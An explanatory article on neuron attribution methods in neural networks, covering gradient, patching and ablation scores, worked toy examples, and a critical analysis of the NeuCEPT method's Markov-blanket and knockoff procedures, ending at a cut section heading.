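# Neuron attribution: finding the neurons behind a model's behaviour, and how the methods fail

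## How neurons are scored and what counts as a mechanism

Neuron attribution methods estimate how much each internal unit of a neural network contributes to the network's output. They belong to interpretability research, which studies the computations inside trained networks. An analyst chooses an output, such as the probability that an image classifier assigns to "goldfish" or that a language model assigns to the next word "Paris", then scores every unit and ranks the units by score. People use the rankings to prune and steer networks, but mostly to explain them. These explanations treat the top-ranked units as the mechanism, meaning the internal computation that produces the output. Whether this is justified depends a good deal on how the analyst computed the scores.

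### Neurons and activations

A neural network passes numbers through a series of layers. The layers between input and output are hidden layers, and a hidden neuron is one unit in such a layer, with a single value, its activation, for any given input. In the plainest design neuron $j$ computes

$$a_j = f\Big(\sum_i w_{ji}\,a_i + b_j\Big)$$

where the $a_i$ are the activations in the previous layer, the weights $w_{ji}$ and the bias $b_j$ are numbers that training has settled, and $f$ is a nonlinear function. A common $f$ is the ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. A ReLU neuron "fires" when its activation is above zero. Many image classifiers apply the same weights at every place in the picture, and studies of them usually score all the neurons that share those weights, a filter, as one unit.

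Most language models are transformers. A transformer alternates attention layers, which carry information between positions in the text, with MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons, or feed-forward layers), which work on each position separately. An MLP layer expands the vector $h$ at a position into a longer list of activations and then projects that list back down. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, wrote the result as a weighted sum:

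$$\text{MLP}(h) = \sum_i k_i\,v_i$$

Each neuron has a fixed vector $v_i$, and its activation $k_i$ sets how much of that vector the layer adds to the model's running state. In one 16-layer model, each layer had 4,096 neurons, and a typical input made between 10% and 50% of them fire. Llama 3 and Qwen3 use a gated activation, $k_i = f(w^{\text{gate}}_i\!\cdot h)\,(w^{\text{up}}_i\!\cdot h)$. *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (2025) writes the output of these gated layers as the same kind of weighted sum. A gated activation can be negative, so it is less clear what counts as firing in these models.

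Papers use the word "neuron" for different things. Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, apply it to the vector $v_i$, a column of a weight matrix, and call $k_i$ its coefficient. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, apply it to any single dimension of any component's output. The choice affects the size of circuits, which are small subsets of components that carry out a task. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that circuits of MLP activations in Llama 3.1 8B were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output coordinates. They hypothesize that this is because $f$ acts on each activation separately, which gives individual activations a special role that the output coordinates lack.

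### The scores, worked on one neuron

A network small enough to compute by hand shows how the scores differ. It has one input $x$, one neuron with activation $a = 2x$, and an output $z = \min(a, 1)$. The example comes from *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018), though the formula printed there has a maximum where a minimum is needed to produce the paper's numbers. At $x=1$, the activation is 2 and the output is saturated at 1, so small changes in $a$ don't affect it. At $x=0$, both are 0. The neuron is the only path from input to output, so a sensible method would attribute the full increase from 0 to 1 to it. Suppose the class under study consists of four inputs, $x = 1, 1, 0.25$ and $0$.

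**Activation.** The simplest scores are the mean activation, $\frac{1}{N}\sum_n a(x_n)$, and the firing frequency, the share of inputs with $a > 0$. Here they are 1.125 and 75%. Computing them takes one forward pass (one run of the network) per input. Neither uses the output, so neither would change if the next layer multiplied $a$ by zero or by minus one. When Yu and Ananiadou zeroed the ten MLP neurons with the largest coefficients in Llama-7B, the mean probability of the correct answer rose slightly, from 21.5% to 22.9%. Zeroing the ten neurons picked by their own output-based score cut it to 9.2%.

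**Gradient times activation** scores a neuron by $a \cdot \partial z/\partial a$, where $a$ is the neuron's activation and the gradient $\partial z/\partial a$ is the rate at which the output $z$ changes as the activation changes. One backward pass computes the gradients for every neuron, so the method takes nearly as little compute as reading activations.

**Integrated gradients.** Instead of one gradient at the final activation, this score averages the gradient along a path from a baseline value $a'$ to $a$:

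$$(a-a')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial z}{\partial a}\Big|_{a'+\alpha(a-a')}\,d\alpha$$

The baseline represents "no information". It is often a black picture for images, and a zero vector or a matched prompt with a different answer for text. In practice, programs approximate the integral with a sum over a few steps. Arora and colleagues use ten steps, and *Truth Neurons* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) uses twenty. In the small network, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the exact score is $2 \times \tfrac12 = 1$, while a five-step sum gives 0.8.

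One of the two ways to follow the path is to move the network's input from its baseline to its actual value and let the neuron's activation change with it. Dhamdhere and colleagues named the resulting score conductance. The conductances of all the neurons in a layer add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, proved that conductance equals integrated gradients computed along that path at the hidden layer, which made it much easier to program. Their implementation was still slow, taking 564 seconds with ten steps on a small digit classifier, compared with 14 seconds for a single-gradient score.

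The other way is to vary the neuron's own activation while holding everything else fixed. If the integral is exact, the score then equals the difference in output that an intervention on the neuron would give, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. Programs usually vary a whole layer at once so that its neurons can share the same passes through the model, and the score then no longer equals that difference.

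**Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP).** LRP treats the output value as relevance and passes it back layer by layer, giving each neuron a share proportional to the weighted activation $w_{ji}a_i$ that it sent forward. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) proved in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* that a standard version of LRP equals activation times a modified gradient, in which the ratio $f(u)/u$ replaces the slope $f'(u)$ at each nonlinearity. At $a=2$ that ratio is $\tfrac12$, and the score is 1. But the score depends on how the network is written. The function $\min(a,1)$ equals $1-\text{ReLU}(1-a)$, and on a network written that way LRP returns 0, because the bias absorbs all the relevance. RelP, a related method that Arora and colleagues prefer, freezes each nonlinearity at its current ratio and needs one backward pass,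 compared with the ten they use for integrated gradients.

**Ablation** sets a neuron's activation $a$ to a constant $c$, which may be zero or the neuron's mean over a dataset. The score is the resulting drop in output, $z(a) - z(a \leftarrow c)$. Each neuron needs its own forward pass.

**Activation patching.** The replacement value comes from another input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, set out the procedure. Run a model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", overwrite one activation with the saved value, and measure how far the output shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris". With $m$ for the output measure, "clean" for the prompt that shows the behaviour and "noise" for the other, the effect is

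$$I(a) = m\big(x_{\text{clean}};\ a \leftarrow a(x_{\text{noise}})\big) - m(x_{\text{clean}})$$

The pair of prompts determines what the experiment can detect. These two prompts differ only in the landmark, so a neuron that responds to any question about places has the same value in both and scores zero. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that the choice of output measure and corrupted prompt can also change the findings.

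**Attribution patching.** Patching every neuron one at a time is hopeless in a large model. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron nodes in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, since each neuron counts once per position. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together, from two forward passes and one backward pass, by assuming that the output responds in a straight line:

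$$\hat I(a) = \big(a(x_{\text{noise}}) - a(x_{\text{clean}})\big)\cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\Big|_{x_{\text{clean}}}$$

This is the first term of a Taylor expansion of the patching effect. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) found that the omitted terms depend mainly on nonlinearity in the downstream network. If the second prompt's activation is replaced with zero, the formula becomes gradient times activation with the sign reversed.

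The table gives the values for the small network at $x=1$, with $x=0$ as baseline and as second input.

| Score | Arithmetic | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | $2$ | 2 |
| Gradient × activation | $2 \times 0$ | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | $2 \times \tfrac12$ | 1 |
| LRP | $2 \times \tfrac12$ | 1 |
| Zero ablation | $1 - 0$ | 1 |
| Mean ablation (mean 1.125) | $1 - 1$ | 0 |
| Activation patching, $x=0$ into $x=1$ | $0 - 1$ | −1 |
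| Attribution patching, same direction | $(0-2) \times 0$ | 0 |
| Activation patching, $x=1$ into $x=0$ | $1 - 0$ | 1 |
| Attribution patching, same direction | $(2-0) \times 1$ | 2 |

Removing the neuron eliminates the output, but the local gradient gives the neuron a score of zero. The result is similar for a smooth output such as $z = \tanh(a)$, where gradient times activation is 0.14 and zero ablation gives 0.96. Attribution patching estimates an effect of size 0 from one end and 2 from the other, when the true size is 1. Mean ablation fails for a different reason, because the mean activation is high enough to saturate the output and substituting it changes nothing.

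Dhamdhere and colleagues compared scores with ablation for the top filters of an image classifier on 100 photographs. The correlation with the effect of removing a filter was 0.07 for activation, 0.79 for conductance and 0.92 for gradient times activation. They warn that removing one filter at a time is almost a gradient measurement, which inflates the last figure. Even so, the result suggests that saturation is something to check for rather than a reason to abandon gradients. Different formulas can also give the highest scores to mostly the same neurons. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), RelP and integrated gradients shared 44 of their top 50 neurons for a syntactic task in Pythia-1B, a small open language model. That study used the scores to pick candidate neurons, which it then tested causally.

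### From single inputs to a ranking

All these scores apart from mean activation and firing frequency belong to one input, or one pair. A claim about "the neurons for goldfish" needs one number per neuron for the whole class, and the usual step is to average:

$$S(a) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} s(a; x)$$

The analyst then keeps the $k$ neurons with the highest $S$. Arora and colleagues use 300 sentence pairs per task, and Dhamdhere and colleagues aggregate over about 30 training images per label.

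Over the four inputs of the small network, the neuron's average score is 0.625 under zero ablation but 0.125 under gradient times activation, with all of the 0.125 coming from $x=0.25$, where the neuron fires weakly. A neuron that raises the output by 1 on half the inputs and lowers it by 1 on the other half averages to zero, so Kramár and colleagues take the absolute value of each estimate before averaging. Li and colleagues add a consistency filter that keeps only neurons among the most salient on at least 40% of the examples, so it drops a neuron that matters greatly on only a third of them. Plain averaging also favours consistent neurons, since an effect of 0.4 on every input gives a higher average than an effect of 1.0 on a third of them and none on the rest. A class average can therefore hide the neurons of a less common processing route.

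### Four claims about a high-scoring neuron

Suppose a neuron scores highest for refusal, which is when a language model declines a harmful request. A researcher who calls it a "refusal neuron" could mean any of four things.

The neuron may *fire with* refusal, meaning that its activation is high when the model refuses. This is a weak claim, because it is also true of a neuron that fires on every prompt.

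The neuron may *carry information about* refusal, meaning its activation helps predict whether the model will refuse. Researchers test this by training a simple classifier, called a probe, on the activation. If the probe succeeds, the activation contains the information, but the rest of the model may not use it.

The neuron may *change* refusal when someone alters it. Testing this requires an intervention, by ablation or patching. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use refusal as an example in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. They argue that such a result shows only that intervening on the neuron changes refusal under the tested conditions. It does not show that the neuron is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold for a new kind of jailbreak.

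Or the neuron may *form part of a described mechanism*, in which case researchers can say what sets its activation, what its output feeds into and how refusal results, and can test each link separately. Heimersheim and Nanda give a toy example in which a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and one MLP neuron responds to the combination by making "Prize" more likely. If this account is right, cutting the path from the head to the neuron should break the completion, which a researcher can check.

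Activation statistics measure only whether a neuron fires with a behaviour, while gradient-based scores estimate what an intervention would do. Sajjad and colleagues list attribution next to ablation among "causation-based" methods. That label is too strong for attribution, since the small network has a gradient score of 0 and an ablation effect of 1.

Even real interventions leave room for rival mechanisms. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, consider a component A that feeds a component B, with outputs $a$ and $b$. Patch A, and B recomputes; in the simplest case $b$ moves along a line $b = ma + c$. Patch B, and A stays at its clean value $a_0$. One-at-a-time patching therefore visits two lines and nothing else. Now take any theory of how the output depends on $a$ and $b$ and add the term

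$$\lambda\,(a-a_0)(b-ma-c)$$

The term is zero on both lines, so every value of $\lambda$ fits the data equally well, but the theories make different predictions for when A and B change together. Only an experiment that sets both can distinguish between them. The difference may be small in practice. In a GPT-2 circuit that decides which of two names completes a sentence, the same group found that changing an upstream attention head altered a downstream head's effect by a median of 2.62% of its typical size. They treat that result as exploratory.

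Lin and Liu (2026) write in *Position* that "validation is not identification." A large patching effect supports a mechanism only under assumptions, for instance that the patch did not activate a dormant pathway and that the chosen components cover every causal route. They selected and read ten interpretability papers, and none had a section stating such assumptions. The sample is small and hand-picked, so it shows that the omission occurs in prominent work but not how common it is in the field.

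### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

Three properties make intervention claims more exact. Neurons are *necessary* for a behaviour if it fails without them, and *sufficient* if intervening on them alone produces it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) pairs necessity with ablation and sufficiency with patching the neurons' values from a run that has the relevant information into a run that lacks it. Neurons are *specific* if intervening on matched random neurons does not have the same effect.

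The components that are necessary for a behaviour can differ from those that are sufficient for it. In the "Nobel Peace" toy example, putting corrupted values into a clean run shows that the head, the neuron and both word embeddings are necessary. Putting clean values into a corrupted run, one component at a time, restores the answer only at the neuron. The neuron is sufficient because its clean value already contains everything the earlier components computed. An analyst who ran only the second experiment would therefore miss the head. To score a whole set of neurons, Arora and colleagues replace the activation of every neuron outside the set with its mean and report the fraction of the behaviour that remains, which they call faithfulness.

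Failing a necessity test is also only weak evidence that a neuron is unimportant. When an analyst removes a component, normally idle backup components can take over part of its work, so the output falls by less than the component was contributing. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which the backup replaced about 70% of the lost contribution, so a component that contributed $X$ would appear to contribute only about $0.3X$.

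Showing that an effect is specific to the chosen neurons requires a control. Li and colleagues zeroed 37 "truth neurons" in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and accuracy on two-choice questions written to elicit false answers fell from 62.15% to 43.31%. Zeroing 37 randomly drawn neurons left accuracy at 62.10%. In OLMo-2-7B, zeroing the 655 neurons the method picked lowered accuracy from 50.76% to 49.38%, though that model was barely above chance before the intervention. The random neurons matched the chosen ones only in number. Many neurons do little on any given prompt, so a uniform draw is a weak control, and one that also matched layer and typical activation would make a harder test.

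## One label reached by different routes: the NeuCEPT study

A classifier might label one photograph "goldfish" because it shows orange scales and another because it shows a glass bowl, using different neurons for each. A ranking of the neurons for "goldfish" may hide this difference, depending on how the analyst combines the neurons' scores from individual images.

### What the average hides

Take a network in which the score for a class is

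$$y = 3c + 2a + b$$

where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are neurons whose activations are either 0 or 1. The class contains 100 inputs. Neuron $c$ fires on all of them, $a$ fires on 60 and $b$ fires on the other 40. So 60 inputs reach the label through $c$ and $a$, with a score of 5, and 40 reach it through $c$ and $b$, with a score of 4.

Because the output is linear, gradient times activation is just a neuron's weight times its activation. It equals the drop in output when an analyst sets the neuron to zero, so saturation can't distort it. Averaging over the class gives these values:

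| Neuron | Weight | Inputs on which it fires | Mean score | Information about the route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $c$ | 3 | 100 | 3.0 | 0 bits |
| $a$ | 2 | 60 | 1.2 | 0.971 bits |
| $b$ | 1 | 40 | 0.4 | 0.971 bits |

The last column is the mutual information between the neuron and the route, which is how much knowing the neuron's activation reduces uncertainty about the route. Before the activation is known, that uncertainty is $-0.6\log_2 0.6 - 0.4\log_2 0.4 = 0.971$ bits. Knowing whether $a$ fires removes all of it, but $c$ always fires, so knowing that it fires removes none.

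An analyst who keeps only the top neuron therefore keeps $c$ and loses the information about which route an input took. Keeping two neurons would solve the problem here, but a real layer may have hundreds of neurons like $c$, enough to fill any short list. The ranking correctly orders neurons by contribution, since $c$ adds the most to every input's score, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know which inputs the network handles differently.

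The scores contain that information before they are averaged. Listed in the order $c$, $a$, $b$, the scores are $(3, 2, 0)$ for every input on the larger route and $(3, 0, 1)$ for every input on the smaller route, so any clustering algorithm would separate the two groups. The problem in this example is the averaging, not the attribution formula. Even ranking the neurons by the variance of their scores would put $a$ and $b$ above $c$, since the variance is 0.96 for $a$, 0.24 for $b$ and 0 for $c$. Mean ablation works in a similar way. Replacing $c$ with its mean changes nothing on any input, while replacing $a$ with its mean of 0.6 lowers the output by 0.8 on 60 inputs and raises it by 1.2 on the other 40. Those effects cancel in a plain average, but their absolute values average 0.96 for $a$, 0.48 for $b$ and 0 for $c$.

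*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which clusters per-input scores to find classifiers that give right answers for wrong reasons. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's posture.) SpRAy computes an LRP heatmap for each image, shrinks the heatmaps to a common size, clusters them by similarity, and uses the spectrum of the similarity graph to judge which clusters to inspect. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) illustrates SpRAy on handwritten zeros, half of them red and half white.

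SpRAy clusters heatmaps of pixel scores, but the same procedure works on lists of neuron scores. Later work on language models also clusters the scores of individual examples. A cluster still needs interpretation, because two photographs that differ only in where the fish is can have quite different heatmaps.

Another way to remove neurons like $c$ is to compare a group of inputs with a contrasting group. Chang, Kwon and Choi (2023) do this in *Understanding Distributed Representations of Concepts in Deep Neural Networks without Supervision*. If two inputs to a ReLU network switch on exactly the same neurons in all later layers, those layers apply the same linear function to both, which is a fairly precise sense in which the inputs share a route. Exact matches are rare in a large network, so for a chosen image they find the images whose on/off patterns differ from its own in the fewest neurons.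 They then select the neurons whose states agree within this group and disagree with a negative set. In the three-neuron network, with a group from the larger route and a negative set from the smaller one, $c$ is on in both and gets no credit, while $a$ and $b$ get the maximum. The method needs no labels for the subgroups, but it uses only whether neurons fire, so it can select a neuron that has no effect on the output.

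### Neurons that carry information about the output

In *NeuCEPT*, Vu, Nguyen and Thai (2022) posed the problem for hidden neurons by asking whether similar predictions on different inputs come from the same mechanism. They treated the mechanism as an unobserved variable with a few possible values, which determines how the network generates each prediction. The task was then to find neurons whose activations reveal this variable.

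Their search starts at the output and works backwards. Let $Z_l$ be the activations of layer $l$, $N_l$ the set of its neurons, and $Y$ the network's output for the class, before conversion to a probability. In each layer the method seeks a small set $S_l$ of "critical neurons" with the most information about the critical neurons of the next layer:

$$S_l = \arg\max_{S \subseteq N_l} I\big(Z_l^{S};\ Z_{l+1}^{S_{l+1}}\big)$$

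Here $I$ is mutual information, $Z_l^S$ is the activations of the neurons in $S$, and a separate constraint keeps $S$ small. At the last hidden layer, the target is $Y$ itself. The formulation requires each layer to depend on earlier ones only through the layer just before it. Networks with skip connections don't satisfy this unless the analyst counts the activations that skip a layer as part of that layer.

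In the three-neuron network, the objective works as intended. The output is 5 on one route and 4 on the other, so $a$ has 0.971 bits of information about $Y$. The neuron that ranks first in the class average, $c$, has none, so it is not selected.

The example depends, though, on the two routes giving different scores. Change the weight of $b$ from 1 to 2, so that

$$y = 3c + 2a + 2b$$

and the output is 5 on every input. A constant has no mutual information with anything, so a method that seeks dependence on the output finds nothing, although the network still uses two routes. The per-input scores still separate them, as $(3, 2, 0)$ and $(3, 0, 2)$.

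The difficulty remains even when outputs vary within a class, as real outputs do. If we add a neuron $d$ with weight 1 that fires on half the inputs of each route, perhaps because those pictures are brighter, the output becomes $5 + d$. Neuron $d$ then has one bit of information about $Y$ and none about the route, while $a$ has information about the route and none about $Y$. Vu and colleagues require that critical neurons reduce the uncertainty about the mechanism, a condition they call explainability power. Maximizing $I(Z^S; Y)$ meets this condition only if the class score varies with the mechanism, so the objective is better suited to routes that make the network more or less confident than to routes that work equally well.

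### Markov blankets and the precision guarantee

Solving the sequence of objectives exactly is impractical because the number of possible subsets grows exponentially with the number of neurons, and estimating the joint distribution of many activations takes an enormous number of samples. Vu and colleagues instead use an idea from graphical models.

The Markov blanket of a variable $T$ in layer $l$, written $M_l(T)$, is the smallest set of neurons in that layer such that, once their activations are known, the rest of the layer gives no further information about $T$. (Some writers call any such set a "blanket" and a minimal one a "boundary".) The blanket contains all the layer's information about $T$, so it maximises the objective. In principle, one could find the blanket of $Y$ in the last hidden layer, then the blanket of those neurons in the layer before, and so on back to the input.

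A blanket can include neurons that matter only in combination, which testing neurons one at a time can miss. In *Panning for Gold*, Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016) give an example with two independent coin flips, where the outcome is 1 if exactly one coin lands heads. Neither coin is correlated with the outcome, yet together they determine it, so testing each coin separately would miss both. Testing neurons separately would also pick up neurons that have no influence but are correlated with an influential one.

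Theorem 1 of the NeuCEPT study replaces the chain of blankets with something easier. It states that

$$M_l(Y) \subseteq S_l$$

so the blanket of the output in any layer lies inside the set that the backward search would return there. The proof for two layers goes as follows. The network has no randomness, so the neurons in $M_1(Y)$ determine $Y$. The set $S_0$ in turn determines those neurons, and therefore determines $Y$ as well. If there is a unique smallest set of layer-0 neurons that determines $Y$, every set that determines $Y$ must contain it, and so $S_0$ contains $M_0(Y)$. The same argument extends to more layers.

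The algorithm can therefore treat each layer separately, pairing its activations with $Y$ and ignoring the layers in between. Any selected neuron in the output's blanket, $M_l(Y)$, is also in $S_l$. So if on average at least a share $p$ of the selected neurons are in $M_l(Y)$, at least the same share are in $S_l$, which is the "precision guarantee" in the paper's subtitle.

The guarantee limits only false inclusions. A procedure that returned very few neurons could satisfy it while missing most of $S_l$, and a neuron that belongs to $S_l$ but not to $M_l(Y)$ is not a target of the easier search. The guarantee also doesn't cover the route to the output, because it concerns only membership of a set defined by that output.

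### Knockoffs as decoy neurons

NeuCEPT then uses Model-X knockoffs to estimate the blanket with a known error rate. Candès and colleagues developed this statistical method for problems such as finding the genes related to a disease. It makes a decoy, or knockoff, for every variable and keeps only the variables that clearly outperform their decoys.

For neurons, the procedure runs like this. Record the activations $X_1, \dots, X_p$ on many inputs. Generate knockoffs $\tilde X_1, \dots, \tilde X_p$ without looking at the output, in such a way that swapping any neurons with their knockoffs leaves the joint distribution of all $2p$ variables unchanged. Then fit a model that predicts the output from neurons and knockoffs together, and compute for each neuron

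$$W_j = (\text{importance of } X_j) - (\text{importance of } \tilde X_j)$$

The importance might be the absolute size of a regression coefficient. A neuron is "null" if it adds no information about the output once all the other neurons are known. For a null neuron, the real activation and the decoy are interchangeable, so $W_j$ is equally likely to be positive or negative. Write $n_+(t)$ for the number of neurons with $W_j \ge t$ and $n_-(t)$ for the number with $W_j \le -t$. Then $n_-(t)$ is a slightly pessimistic estimate of how many null neurons $n_+(t)$ includes. Candès and colleagues set the threshold $\tau$ at the smallest positive $t$ for which

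$$\frac{1 + n_-(t)}{n_+(t)} \le q$$

and select every neuron with $W_j \ge \tau$. The expected share of null neurons among those selected, called the false discovery rate, is then at most $q$. NeuCEPT's precision is $p = 1 - q$.

The numerator of the formula in the NeuCEPT paper counts neurons with $W_j \le t$ instead of $W_j \le -t$, apparently because of a missing minus sign. As printed, the numerator would count almost every unselected neuron, so the ratio could rarely fall below $q$.

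Suppose $q = 0.4$, ten neurons have $W_j \ge t$ and three have $W_j \le -t$. The ratio is $(1+3)/10 = 0.4$, so the procedure accepts all ten, with an estimate that up to four may be false. Because of the added 1, the procedure returns at least three neurons or none at $q = 0.4$, and at least ten or none at $q = 0.1$. If a single neuron separates the routes, the procedure can't isolate it at a strict error rate.

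The mathematics is exact when the analyst knows the joint distribution of the variables. Nobody knows this distribution for the activations of a trained network, so the analyst has to estimate it from data. It helps that the analyst can run the network on as many unlabelled inputs as the dataset allows. But ReLU activations pile up at exactly zero, so the convenient Gaussian approximation describes them poorly. Candès and colleagues offer preliminary evidence that knockoffs tolerate some error in the estimated distribution, but this is not a guarantee for activations. Controlling the error rate also doesn't ensure that the procedure finds most of the relevant variables. With a linear regression as the importance measure, it would miss the two coin flips just as one-at-a-time tests do.

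A small later study, *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025), applied knockoffs to a language model. It used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a much longer list of features, with few active at once. From 32,768 features in one layer of Pythia-70M, Enkhbayar kept the 512 with the highest average activation and tested which predicted whether a film review was positive. At $q = 0.1$, with a Gaussian approximation, the procedure selected 129. By the threshold formula, at most 11 features can have had an equally large negative $W_j$.

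Enkhbayar concludes that the other three-quarters are noise or spurious correlations, but that doesn't follow. Knockoffs limit false discoveries, not misses, and a feature that duplicates another can fail the test while carrying plenty of signal. The first filter also favours features that are active on most inputs, which repeats the problem with class averages, and he acknowledges that it may miss rare but important ones. More fundamentally, his response variable was the human label, which a feature could predict even if Pythia-70M never used that feature. NeuCEPT uses the network's own output as the response, which bears more directly on the model's mechanism.

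### When neurons duplicate each other

The proof of Theorem 1 requires the Markov blanket to be unique, but in the three-neuron network it isn't. Every input there activates exactly one of $a$ and $b$, so $a = 1 - b$ and the output simplifies to $4 + a$, or equally to $5 - b$. Either neuron alone determines the output, so $\{a\}$ and $\{b\}$ are both minimal Markov blankets, and the data give no reason to choose one over the other.

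The theorem can then fail. Suppose a neuron $d$ in the next layer copies $a$, and the output copies $d$. A search for the output's blanket may return $\{a\}$, while a search for $d$'s blanket returns $\{b\}$. Both answers are correct, but neither set contains the other.

Knockoffs have a related problem. Neurons $a$ and $b$ each add nothing once the other is known, so both count as null under the definition above. Selecting either would be a false discovery, even though each holds all 0.971 bits about the route. Candès and colleagues describe a similar case with three variables, any two of which determine the third. The outcome depends on them in a way that makes any pair an equally good blanket, so all three are null. They regard such cases as pathological and point out that adding a little independent noise to one variable restores a unique answer.

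This is less clearly reassuring for neural networks. The intersection property, a rule about how conditional independences combine, is sufficient for uniqueness, but *Markov Boundary Discovery with Ridge Regularized Linear Models* (2015) notes that deterministic relations between variables can violate it. Neurons in one layer are all deterministic functions of the same previous layer. *Uncovering Meanings of Embeddings via Partial Orthogonality* (2023) reports that the property rarely holds for embeddings, the vectors that represent words or images, though it uses a geometric counterpart of statistical independence. Biologists have the same difficulty with gene activity. *Analysis and Computational Dissection of Molecular Signature Multiplicity* shows that a set of genes predicts a trait as well as possible, with no redundant members, exactly when it is a Markov boundary, so if there are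 several boundaries, there are several equally good sets.

Near-duplicate neurons cause trouble even when noise makes the blanket unique. If two neurons have a correlation of $-0.99$, each knockoff in the simplest Gaussian construction has a correlation of at least 0.98 with its original neuron. The knockoffs are so similar to the originals that $W_j$ will usually be close to zero, and the procedure will tend to select neither neuron. The error guarantee still holds, but the selection may miss the neurons that identify the route. If the procedure does select one of the two, this shows that the neuron helps tell the inputs apart, but not that it is the only one that does. Joshi and colleagues make the same point about circuits.

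### Testing the clusters on known subclasses

After selecting neurons, NeuCEPT clusters the inputs by their activations on those neurons and treats each cluster as a candidate mechanism. The reasoning is that inputs with similar activations probably went through similar processing. *Cluster Paths* (2025), a later method that clusters activations at every layer and describes each input by its sequence of clusters, explicitly presents this inference as a hypothesis.

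Checking it requires a network whose mechanisms are known in advance. Vu and colleagues try to make one with what they call prior-knowledge training. They train a network to recognize fine classes, such as the ten handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset, then retrain it to give coarser labels that each cover several of those classes. The digits under one coarse label then serve as the known mechanisms behind that label. They do the same with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

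The measure of success is cluster entropy, which is how mixed the original classes are within each cluster. A cluster of only fours has an entropy of 0 bits, and one split evenly between fours and sixes has 1 bit. In the three-neuron network, clustering on $a$ would give 0 bits, while clustering on $c$ would put all the inputs together and leave 0.971 bits. Vu and colleagues report that, on both datasets, NeuCEPT consistently detected the mechanisms that training had embedded.

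For comparison, they took four attribution methods, summed each neuron's scores over the class, selected the top neurons and clustered the inputs on those. They conclude that highly attributed neurons need not identify mechanisms. The three-neuron network shows why this is true of class-level rankings. But the comparison changes both the scoring formula and the sum over the class, and the sum alone is enough to produce the failure. A baseline that clustered the per-input scores, as SpRAy does with pixels, or ranked neurons by the variance of their scores would have tested attribution itself.

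Low entropy may not show that the network still uses the digits, because they could remain readable in the activations after retraining without being used. Similarly, activations can separate fine classes even in networks that never received the fine labels. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs, such as aeroplanes with dogs and cats with ships, and trained a ResNet-18 on only the five merged labels. By the end of training, the last-layer activations had formed five tight groups. Within each group, however, two subgroups matching the original classes remained, even after 1,000 passes through the data. A linear classifier trained on labels recovered by clustering reached over 93% accuracy on the original test set, about as good as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels.

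So an analyst could recover fine classes from a network that wasn't trained to output them. Yang and colleagues found the subgroups only in some networks, though: they appeared in ResNet and DenseNet models but not in VGG, an older design. Recovery also depended on how similar the classes were. When they trained on natural groupings from a larger dataset, bicycles and motorcycles stayed mixed with each other but separated from buses and trains.

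The fine classes may still match the network's routes. A network that gives aeroplanes and dogs one label very likely relies on different features for each, since the pictures have little in common. But cluster entropy would be low even if it didn't. The raw pixels of handwritten digits already separate partly by digit, so the entropy for the selected neurons needs to be compared with that for random neurons from the same layer.

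Studies of probes have found that the information a probe can read from a model's activations can differ from the information the model uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. In the middle layers, patching the activations at the objects' positions flipped the answer, even though probes recovered little about the count from them. In the final layer, a probe could read the count from the same positions with high accuracy, but patching them no longer affected the answer. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compared the features a probe relied on with those the model relied on. Removing features that both used flipped the model's output substantially more often than removing the same number of features that only the probe used.

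### What an intervention on a route would look like

Vu and colleagues also ran an ablation test, in which adding noise to the selected neurons strongly affected the predictions. This is useful evidence that the neurons matter to the output, but it doesn't show that they distinguish routes. In the three-neuron network, noise in $c$ would disrupt the output more than the same noise in $a$ or $b$, even though $c$ has no information about the route.

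Patching from one route to the other doesn't show whether $a$ and $b$ matter either. If an input takes the larger route and we set $a$ and $b$ to their values on the smaller one, the score drops from 5 to 4. If the label requires only 3.5, the prediction stays the same. We should expect this when both routes lead to the same label, so an unchanged prediction is no evidence that the neurons are idle.

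It is more informative to remove the neurons of one route at a time and measure the effect on both groups of inputs. Setting $a$ to zero lowers the score from 5 to 3 on its 60 inputs, which lose the label, and leaves the other 40 at 4. Setting $b$ to zero lowers those 40 to 3 and leaves the 60 unchanged. If the neurons only reflected the kind of input, neither removal would have this selective effect. Clusters of activations can suggest which neurons and inputs to test, but they can't replace the experiment.

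### Goldfish, bees and chest X-rays

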